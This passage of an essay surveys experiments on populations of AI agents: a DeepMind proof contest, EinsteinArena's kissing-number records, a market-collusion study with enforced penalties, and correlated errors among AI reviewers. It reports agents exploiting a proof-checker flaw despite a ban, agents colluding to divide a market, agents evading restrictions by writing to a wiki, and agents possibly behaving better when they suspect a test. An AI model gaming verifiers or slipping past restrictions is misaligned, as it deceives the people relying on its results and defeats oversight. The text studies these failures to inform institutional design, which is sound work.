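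All four groups had the same training and the same ban, so the differences between them must come from the agents' personas, what each happened to read, and chance. When a company tests whether its model keeps a norm, it therefore learns roughly how often a copy will keep it, and in a large population even rare lapses matter. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of starting to cheat, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one cheat in a population of a hundred, and near certainty in a population of a thousand. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group may lack safety properties its members have. The OpenAI agents that organized themselves without permission in July 2026 are another reason to test whole populations.

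### How the rules affected the cheating

The priority rule put honest agents at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent began a twenty-minute honest proof just as the cheating started, and other agents were closing problems in random order at the pace of that half hour. By the time it finished, they would have closed 25 of the 34 problems, leaving about a one in four chance that its own was still open. Clark reports that some agents switched to cheating after others had repeatedly used false proofs to take the problems they were working on. One agent that switched wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

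But competition clearly explains only the five converts. The nine exploiters dismissed the ban from the start, and prover-theta looked for a way round the checker because it was stuck, not because it had seen anyone else cheat. If DeepMind had given credit for every accepted proof and kept all the problems open, cheats would no longer have pushed honest agents out, but a false proof would still have been easier than a real one, so some agents would probably have cheated anyway.

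Disclosure both spread the cheating and exposed it. Agents that opened the library to learn good techniques found false proofs, worked out how those proofs had got past the checker, and copied the method into their own notes. An agent called prover-beta read the same proofs, realized what had happened, and messaged three others that "we have been swindled". The Next Web reports DeepMind's view that cutting off communication would have removed this check without preventing the cheating. The claim about losing the check is convincing, but the claim about prevention is less certain. Without the library, each agent would have had to find the flaw for itself, and the cheating would probably have spread more slowly.

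Designers may not be able to stop agents from communicating. In June 2026, OpenAI agents that were only supposed to read the internet found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and discussed how to get around their restrictions. DeepMind could instead have kept the library but delayed each new entry until another agent had checked it, but this would also have slowed the spread of honest techniques.

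Some agents also practiced organized skepticism without being asked. There were 24 whistleblowers and only 14 cheats. Prover-rho privately tested the flaw and confirmed it, chose not to use it, warned everyone on the public board, reported it and left. Prover-beta announced that it would prove nothing more until somebody restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-phi asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

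None of this stopped the cheating. Agents sent complaints to a feedback address that they believed would reach the organizers, but nobody read them until the run was over. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it. Agents that quit in protest left more problems for the cheats, which helped them slightly. The ban also lost force as false proofs went unpunished, and one agent concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

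The threat was weak even in theory. An agent caught cheating would have its submission rejected and get no credit for it, but an agent that could not prove the conjecture would get no credit anyway. Such an agent had nothing to lose by cheating, however likely the checker was to catch it. A penalty that took away some of the credit an agent had already earned, or its right to submit, would have given it a reason not to cheat.

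Some cheaters also sent the organizers suggestions for fixing the flaw they were exploiting. They may have endorsed the norm and broken it anyway, as many human scientists do, according to surveys.

DeepMind's researchers think repairing the checker isn't enough, because agents can look for the next flaw faster than people can fix the last one. They suggest giving agents tools like those the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in many communities that successfully managed shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. These communities punished a first offence lightly and later ones more heavily, and had a local way to settle disputes.

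This suggestion is reasonable, but they did not test it. Whistleblowers with the power to remove proofs might have stopped the cheating within minutes, or cheats might have used the same power against honest rivals. It is also unclear how far the whistleblowers' conduct would carry over to ordinary work. Prover-phi guessed that the researchers had planted the problems to test the agents' alignment, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual. The cheating did recur in independent runs, according to The Next Web.

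### EinsteinArena

A few months earlier, other agents had competed on mathematical problems with much better results. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe EinsteinArena, a website that the company Together AI and Stanford researchers opened in March 2026. Anyone's agent can join. Each problem has a leaderboard, a discussion forum and a verifier that scores submissions, and agents can download the best solutions others have found. By May, agents had beaten the best known results on 11 of the site's 15 problems.

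The best-known of these results concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in a plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. The number in eleven dimensions is unknown, and for about 40 years the largest arrangement found had 582 spheres. A mathematician found one with 592 in 2022, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system then found one with 593.

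EinsteinArena asked for 594. To give partial credit for near misses, its verifier added up the overlaps between spheres. If each sphere has radius 1 and cᵢ is the centre of sphere i, at distance 2 from the middle, the penalty is

C = Σ max(0, 2 − ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖)

summed over all pairs. An arrangement is valid only if the penalty is exactly zero.

For some time the agents made small improvements to an arrangement with a penalty of about 0.156. On 8 April an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement that brought the penalty down to 0.0119. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes how agents then spent hours refining this arrangement and overtaking one another on the leaderboard. An agent called KawaiiCorgi noticed that the official score was awkward to optimize. Two spheres just touch when the inner product of their centres is 2, so it minimized

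Σ (cᵢ·cⱼ − 2)²

over the overlapping pairs instead, which reduced the remaining overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰. It then saw that most of the inner products were very close to whole numbers. Rounding the arrangement to make them exact removed the overlap altogether, giving the community a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

The remaining ten spheres came from a follow-up. Bianchi and colleagues write that they "had agents build on their result". The same rounding method raised the total to 600 fairly easily. The arrangements from 594 to 600 all shared 496 points, so an agent kept those and looked for new points with non-integer coordinates. It found 108 that fitted, using multiples of the square root of two, for a total of 604.

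In April, Together AI announced the 604-sphere arrangement as the agents' achievement, without separating the open community's work from the organizers' follow-up. The community raised the record by one, to 594, and the follow-up raised it by ten, to 604. These counts may understate the community's contribution, because it supplied the starting arrangement and the method for the follow-up, and the website had initially asked it for only 594 spheres.

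The agents competed for places on the leaderboard, but the result depended on their helping one another. Some of this help was compulsory, because the website made leading solutions public. Forum posts were voluntary and did not affect an agent's rank, but agents still used them to explain their methods and ask what others had tried. Heesen's model offers one possible reason why sharing and competition could coexist here. An agent could move up the leaderboard as soon as it made even a slight improvement to a solution, so it got credit for intermediate steps and did not have to hide them until the problem was solved.

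Sharing didn't always lead to progress. On a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping functions, more than ten agents had submitted 22 solutions and opened 37 discussions by mid-April, but none had beaten the solution from Together AI's own agents. Bianchi and colleagues worry that a leaderboard may encourage quick, small gains over slower, more promising work. They require a minimum improvement before an agent can take first place, which discourages trivial changes but could also discourage agents from posting small steps that others could use.

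### Comparing the verifiers

The EinsteinArena agents may not have been more honest than DeepMind's. Bianchi and colleagues report that the agents optimized aggressively against the scoring function, and that the researchers often had to strengthen their verifiers to keep out invalid solutions. The paper does not say whether any agent deliberately exploited a weakness.

A weakness in the kissing-number verifier could have produced a false record without any dishonesty. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ can look like no overlap. The organizers rewrote the verifier overnight, during the competition, and it eventually used 80 digits. Once the agents had an exact arrangement, anyone could easily check it by comparing all 176,121 pairs of spheres without relying on decimals.

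| | DeepMind's run | EinsteinArena's kissing-number problem |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent submitted | A formal proof | The positions of 594 spheres |
| Who could run the verifier | The system checked submissions | Anyone could download and run it |
| Repairs | None during the run | The organizers improved it during the contest |
| After an accepted solution | The problem closed for good | Other agents could study it and try to beat it |
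| What a false success did | It took the problem from honest agents | It would have held first place until the organizers corrected the verifier |

An agent can study a public verifier for weaknesses before submitting anything. But honest agents and outside mathematicians can look for the same weaknesses, and on EinsteinArena they could report them to someone. Publishing DeepMind's checker without giving anyone the job of repairing it would probably have helped cheaters most.

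The two cases differ in too many ways to show that the verifiers, or the credit rules, caused the different outcomes. DeepMind's agents were copies of one model with one owner and worked for about 90 minutes. EinsteinArena's agents ran on various models, belonged to different people and worked for days or weeks. Some had human help. Together AI mentions a student who advised Claude while it worked on one of the record-breaking solutions. A person whose name is linked to an agent also has a reputation to protect, although the website does not require owners to identify themselves.

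There is no comparison within EinsteinArena either. In his conference talk *Einstein Arena*, Zou (2026) says that individual agents could not have reached the kissing-number result by themselves. He does not compare the community with isolated agents with the same amount of computing, so some of its success may have come from more searching. DeepMind's repeated runs make it more likely that something about the set-up encouraged cheating, but they don't identify which part.

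### A simulated market with enforced rules

A controlled experiment on markets comes closer to separating a written norm from an enforced one. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of AI agents run competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit and could not message each other.

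The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each making only the product it can make at lower cost. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this one set out to replicate, the price of each product is 100 dollars minus 50 cents for every unit sold, and each firm can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, each should earn about 1,444 dollars a round. If they divide the market, each can earn 1,800, and customers pay 70 dollars a unit instead of about 63.

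Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the agents simply pursued profit. Under the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring them. Under the third, a program looked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties according to a published schedule, starting with a warning and rising to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit. It could also suspend a firm that persisted, and it reduced the penalties of firms that changed their behaviour.

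They ran 90 markets under each set of rules, using three models in six pairings. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more divided the market was than competition would predict.

| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

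The written ban made no reliable difference. It seemed to help when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, where the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Some of this may be chance, since each pairing had 15 markets under each set of rules. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings.

Enforcement did not make the agents comply from the start. The program penalized or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 markets and issued 427 fines. The agents seem to have learned from the consequences, or at least from being told about them. Each round they received a notice with their status and advice to make both products. No group received these notices without the fines, so clearer and more frequent instructions could explain part of the improvement.

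The comparison favoured the enforced rules in two other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of the penalties in advance and chose one that worked well, whereas the ban was a single fixed text. The program also imposed penalties partly for the same signs of a divided market that determined the collusion score, so a firm could have improved its score by making some of each product while keeping total output low. Profits fell by 16 per cent under enforcement, but fines may account for much of the fall.

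Even so, the drop from 45 severely collusive markets to five is large. It fits the condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give for deterrence,

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. With the figures above, colluding is worth about 356 dollars a round. A fine of 35 per cent of the collusive profit costs 630 dollars, so it removes the gain if it falls in at least 56 per cent of rounds. At 100 per cent, one round in five is enough. A written ban with no penalty makes S zero, and only an agent that cares about the ban itself has any reason to obey it.

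### From markets to research

The market experiment carries over best to norms whose violation a program can detect. A research group could automatically penalize agents that fail to post their data or that submit the same method repeatedly, hoping for a luckier score. False results are harder to detect automatically. In the market, the program could calculate from public figures how divided the market was, but DeepMind had no program that reliably recognized false proofs, or it would have used that program as the checker.

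But even when agents have beaten the checker, a penalty can rely on other agents to report cheating. In DeepMind's run, 24 agents knew that something was wrong, and any one of them could have prompted a closer inspection. Acting on complaints would have raised p, and taking away credit that a cheat had already earned would have raised S. The organizers would also have had to penalize false accusations, or agents could have used complaints to delay their rivals.

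A rule against collusion also targets behaviour that research often needs. Laboratories that divide a problem between them may solve it sooner, whereas firms that agree to stay out of each other's product lines harm their customers. The EinsteinArena agents were learning from one another when they all moved to the same promising arrangement, but a program designed to detect coordinated firms might have flagged them. A research group could therefore adopt the market experiment's schedule of penalties, but it would need different evidence of wrongdoing.

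The agents' instructions differed too. The firms were told to maximize profit, and collusion was a good way to do that in their market. DeepMind told its agents to produce genuine proofs, so the ones that cheated failed at their stated task as well as breaking a rule. This makes their conduct more worrying for people who rely on instructions. But neither experiment tested a model specially trained to keep the norm. Such training might work better than a sentence in the instructions, so a failed ban is weak evidence that training would fail too.

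### Separating disposition from incentive

To separate the effects of training and credit, an experiment would need to vary them independently. It could use two versions of one model, one with ordinary training and one with extra training in scientific honesty, which should include reporting failure when the model can't find a proof. Populations of each version would work on the same problems, using a proof checker with the same known flaw. In half the populations of each version, the first accepted proof would earn all the credit and close the problem. In the other half, agents would get the same amount of computing power whatever they submitted, and every problem would stay open.

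Every agent would also need to learn about the flaw at the same point, perhaps from a note in its files. Otherwise a population might look honest only because no agent had noticed the flaw. A second, sound checker, hidden from the agents, would count the false proofs. The next table gives invented figures for the percentage of agents that use the flaw under three possible outcomes.

| Possible outcome | Ordinary training, race for credit | Ordinary training, no race | Honesty training, race for credit | Honesty training, no race |
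|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training matters most | 37% | 33% | 3% | 2% |
| Credit matters most | 37% | 4% | 34% | 3% |
| Training works only without a race | 37% | 30% | 35% | 2% |

The first outcome would support the view that one well-trained system could uphold the norms on its own. The second would suggest that designers should change the credit rule before they spend more on training. The third would be the most awkward for a company that tests its models one at a time, because its honesty training would seem to work until the copies had to compete.

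The researchers could add enforcement to further populations, with somebody reading complaints and taking credit away from proven cheats. In others, they could hide accepted proofs to test whether agents cheat because they are losing or because they have seen others get away with it. They would have to repeat each condition many times. A hundred agents that read one another's messages are closer to one observation than to a hundred, since a single early cheat can change what all the others do.

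The researchers would also have to keep the agents from recognizing the test, which is difficult when the flaw is deliberate. They could use real research problems and a flaw that once went unnoticed in a working checker. They could then use the logs to count the agents that still suspected a test, and report those agents' results separately.

The model's weights should stay fixed throughout, because training on the results would mix the two causes again. In a later experiment, researchers could train agents on the penalties an institution imposes, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose. Researchers could then remove the penalties and see whether the agents still kept the rules.

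## Whether copies of one model can inform and correct one another

The experiment on honesty and credit might show that training works, with every copy reporting its results truthfully and none caring who gets the credit. The copies could still all make the same mistake, or fail to use something that one of them already knew. The second disagreement is about these knowledge problems, which remain even when everyone has the same aim. People who think one well-trained system could uphold the norms expect its copies to pool what they know and correct one another, while people who want designed institutions doubt that goodwill is enough.

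### The effective number of reviewers

An editor who sends a paper to a hundred reviewers hopes that their mistakes will cancel out, but this happens only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that n reviewers each score the paper, and that the error in each score has variance v, a measure of how widely it varies. Let ρ be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Adding up the scores gives n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv. Averaging divides the total by n², so the variance of the average score is

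v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent reviewers it would be v/n. The panel is therefore worth a smaller number of independent reviewers, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives in the same way:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 reviewers and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of reviewers is about 2. Adding another 900 hardly changes it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for raw errors only if all the reviewers' errors have the same variance. The formula also describes how much noise averaging removes, not how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this difference with a group whose members sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise judge independently.

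In an invented example of this kind, a hundred reviewers judge whether proofs are valid, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. On half the proofs they all follow the same cue and give the same verdict, and on the rest they judge independently. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the panel's effective number is about 2. But the majority is right 85 per cent of the time, because it is almost always right when the reviewers judge independently. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than a 70 to 30 split. Reviewers who all agree have almost certainly followed the same cue, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time, whereas a split shows that they judged independently, so a majority of 70 is almost certainly right.

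### How alike AI models' mistakes are

The measured correlations between AI judges' errors are high enough that large panels are much less useful than they look. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly a thousand items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

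Copies of a model and its close relatives make especially similar mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If those figures held for larger panels, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges if all its judges came from one family, and at most 2.9 if each came from a different family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judges whose training differed only in its random starting point. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models.

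These judges were labelling products or comparing short texts, so the same figures may not hold for copies that review biology papers. The correlation could be lower if mistakes in research are more varied, or higher if the copies all learned the same wrong belief about a field.

Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so choosing more accurate models as reviewers might also make the reviewers less independent.

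A majority vote can miss a correct answer that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. On most of the questions that the majority got wrong, at least one model had the right answer.

### Copies that make the same choices

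Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on groups of its Claude agents. In one, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

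When agents choose the same project, other projects go untried. Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

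In another, more encouraging experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and review one another's findings. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview built their own tools, specialized in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common.

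This result shows that copies can divide a search among themselves, at least when a flaw that one agent misses does not spoil another's work. It doesn't show that the forum made the agents better at searching. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that Anthropic had not assigned to the lone agents. In the code that both searched, the group and the lone agents found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing.

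### A fact that only one member knows

Anthropic also tested whether groups of four agents could combine what they knew. Each group discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions for each model.

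Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. The agents could therefore weigh the evidence well enough but had trouble combining it.

Suppose four copies of a model have to choose between two catalysts. They all know the same three facts in favour of catalyst A, and each knows a different fact in favour of catalyst B. Each copy therefore prefers A, although together they know four facts for B and only three for A. If they begin by stating their preferences, each learns that the other three agree and becomes more confident in A.

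These copies need a disclosure rule even though they aren't rivals and none would gain by hiding anything. A copy doesn't know which of its facts the others lack, and once they all seem to agree, it has little reason to mention another. The rule could, for example, require every copy to list its evidence before any of them states a preference, and let the group vote only after reading the combined list.

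Four copies could also give all their notes to one agent, as in Anthropic's comparison. In a large population, the rule would have to specify which facts everyone should consider. Facts that count against the population's current conclusion would be a sensible choice, since a group in agreement is most likely to overlook them.

Anthropic did not test such a rule, and the result for Mythos 5 suggests that more capable models may need it less. But human groups have the same difficulty, even though most people are able to share what they know. Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups whose members held different facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

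### An unreliable source

Paying more attention to a lone dissenter is risky for a group because the dissenter may be wrong. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four simple programs called scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by noticing that it contradicted the others, but nobody had warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

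Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, however often the scout lied. The smaller Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent as the lies became more frequent. In a research population, a copy with a faulty data file could similarly mislead the others without lying. Its errors might do less damage, though, than lies about exactly the facts that matter.

Anthropic points out that no single level of suspicion would fix both failures. An agent that distrusted everyone more would do better against the lying scout, but would be more likely to ignore the one colleague with the decisive fact. The agent needs to know whom to distrust, which human scientists learn partly by working with the same people for years. A copy that begins each task with an empty memory would need a record of which sources had been right before, and a rule requiring it to check that record.

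### When faster sharing does harm

If copies followed good disclosure rules, they might share everything at once. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which honest scientists can do worse by sharing more. They choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new method that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses the method she thinks is better and revises her opinion of the new one using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

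A new method may be better than the old one but happen to give bad results at first. If everyone hears about those results, they may all go back to the old method. Nobody then produces any more evidence about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman's simulated scientists settled on the better method more often when each heard from only two neighbours than when everyone heard from everyone, though they took longer.

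An invented example shows the size the effect can have. An old drug cures half of all patients, and a new one cures either 60 or 40 per cent. Four doctors each think it 80 per cent likely that the new drug is the better one, and they are right. Each cure multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Since the odds start at 4 to 1, a doctor goes back to the old drug once failures outnumber cures by four. The chance that this ever happens is

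(0.4/0.6)⁴ ≈ 0.20

If the doctors share every result immediately, they all rely on one running total, and there is a 20 per cent chance that all four abandon the better drug. If they work separately, each has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all four do is about 0.15 per cent. Any doctor who carries on will eventually have enough cures to convince the others. These doctors should therefore work apart for a while and then compare results.

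Zollman later applied the model to stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach biopsies, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was correct, but it stayed out of favor until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

Later work has narrowed the model's result. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped only on hard problems, where the community was small, its studies were small or the two methods were nearly equal. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed the assumptions about how scientists interact and when they switch methods, and their results varied greatly with the conditions. Scientists can also share everything and avoid the same mistake by waiting for more evidence before they switch. If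 the four doctors shared all their results but agreed not to change drugs until they had treated a hundred patients between them, their chance of ever abandoning the better drug would fall to about 2 per cent.

Copies are more exposed to this failure in one respect. The scientists in Zollman's model start with different opinions, so somebody usually tries the new method. If copies start with the same opinion, either all of them try it or none do. Both Törnberg and Asaria et al. draw on models like Zollman's when they argue for limits on communication.

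Experiments with AI agents have had mixed results. Anthropic's five AI agents doing alignment research did better with a shared forum than without one, but a hundred agents did better in ten separate teams than in one large team. Designers will probably have to find how long to delay sharing for each kind of problem. The delay should be longest where evidence is noisy and a method that everyone has abandoned is unlikely to be tried again.

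### Better reviewers and independent reviewers

Copies that cannot detect their shared mistakes might still get good criticism from AI reviewers. Individually, these reviewers increasingly do better than people. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from the Nature family of journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, a reviewer running on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 per cent. The AI reviewers also found problems that no human had raised, but they repeated one another's criticisms much more than the human reviewers did.

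Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports a similar result from October 2026. Gary King and Steven Worthington run a service at Harvard that pays scholars to review draft papers. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a review to compare with each of 134 reviews from the service. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated the AI review as better in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time.

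These figures may exaggerate the AI's advantage. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges never saw the papers, so they could not tell whether a criticism was correct. He also notes that King and Worthington did not test whether the judges just preferred the way AI writes. Using another company's model as judge makes self-preference less likely, but that model could still have favoured AI prose in general.

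A test with known mistakes avoids both objections. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, researchers gave 15 models three medical papers in which the organizers of a 2008 study had planted errors, such as a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. The 607 human reviewers in that study had found 27 per cent of them on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 96 per cent. The comparison is partly unfair, because nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped at the first one serious enough to reject the paper. Opus 5.5 did just as well on trials from 2026, so it was probably not relying on what it had read about the older papers.

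Several copies of one AI reviewer can catch fewer flaws than the same number of human reviewers, even if the AI is better than each human. If three humans each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a certain kind of flaw and look for it independently, at least one will notice it 87.5 per cent of the time. If an AI reviewer notices it 70 per cent of the time and its copies all miss the same cases, three copies will also notice it only 70 per cent of the time. One copy and one human would notice it 85 per cent of the time, nearly as often as three humans. Once an AI reviewer finds 96 per cent of flaws by itself, its copies' shared mistakes matter much less, although extra copies might never find the remaining 4 per cent.

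*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that two human reviewers who read the same AI assessment may repeat its errors and investigate the same parts of the submission. The editor may learn more if only one of them sees the assessment.

An editor also cannot judge reviewers' independence from their disagreement alone. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 conference at which AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. Reviewers running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete papers from 1 to 6, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.48. This correlation is different from the ρ in the formula, because two reviewers can also agree when both judge a paper's quality correctly.

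The AI reviewers' average scores differed widely, at 2.3 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.2 for Gemini. On the 79 papers that the AI reviewers rated highest, GPT-5's scores differed from those of human experts by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only favourable results. Gemini therefore differed from the other two mostly because it was too generous, whereas a useful reviewer has to be accurate on the cases that the others get wrong.

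### Hiding who wrote a paper and knowing which model did

Blind review serves universalism by hiding the authors' names, which prevents favouritism. But an editor who wants an independent review of an AI-written paper needs a provenance record showing which model wrote it. Otherwise she may send it to another copy of the same model, which is prone to the same errors.

AI reviewers seem to favour some authors over others. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, cite experiments in which AI judges preferred their own output, and one in which scores rose when the label named Claude as the author and fell when it named Gemini, whichever model had written the text. The evidence from real conferences is weaker. AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers, but the difference disappeared once researchers took the papers' quality into account.

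Leysen and colleagues also tested whether authors' statements about their use of AI affect the ratings AI reviewers give. They took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI reviewers rate the different versions. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or feedback made no reliable difference. Saying that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, lowered the ratings from three of the six. Ratings from Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale. In a simulated conference where one of these three reviewers made the decisions, the reviewer assessed the papers it had accepted a second time. It rejected between 8 and 18 percentage points more of them with the statement than without it.

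Reviewers may have good reason to be wary of experiments that an agent ran, since agents in other studies have skipped work and invented data. But the reviewers in this test marked papers down without checking the code or data, and they rated the same papers higher when the statement said that nobody had used AI. Authors who expect this have a reason to play down what their agents did, which would make the provenance record less reliable.

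Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but hide it from reviewers. The same arrangement would settle most of the conflict in a research population. The editor, or a program that assigns papers, would read the provenance record and choose reviewers that run on other models. The reviewers would see the paper, code and data, but not the author's name or model. After the decision, the editor would publish the record and name the reviewers' models. Törnberg would also have each reviewer record a verdict before reading the others', so that the first opinion doesn't influence the rest.

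Provenance records can even help enforce universalism. A model may recognize its own style in an anonymous paper, so blind review might not stop it from favouring its own work. An editor who can see from the records which model wrote the paper can assign a different model to review it. The editor might have favourites too, but a published rule for assigning reviewers and a public log of assignments would make such favouritism easier to detect.

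An editor should choose reviewers by which mistakes they miss in tests, as well as by which company made them. Suppose she plants 100 mistakes of the kind the author's model tends to make. Another copy of that model finds 60 of them, and a weaker model from a different company finds only 50. If those 50 include 30 of the 40 that the copy missed, the two reviewers together find 90. A second copy might add almost nothing to the first. If only one model is available, the editor can still make its copies somewhat more independent by giving them different evidence. One could read the paper while another reanalyses the raw data without seeing the author's conclusions.

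Company names can mislead an editor about which models are related. Kim and colleagues compared several models, including one from Google and one from the company Writer. When both of these models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although neither company had publicly described a direct connection between them. An editor who relied on names would have counted them as two independent reviewers. She could have discovered the problem by planting mistakes and comparing which ones each model missed, without asking either company how it had built its model.
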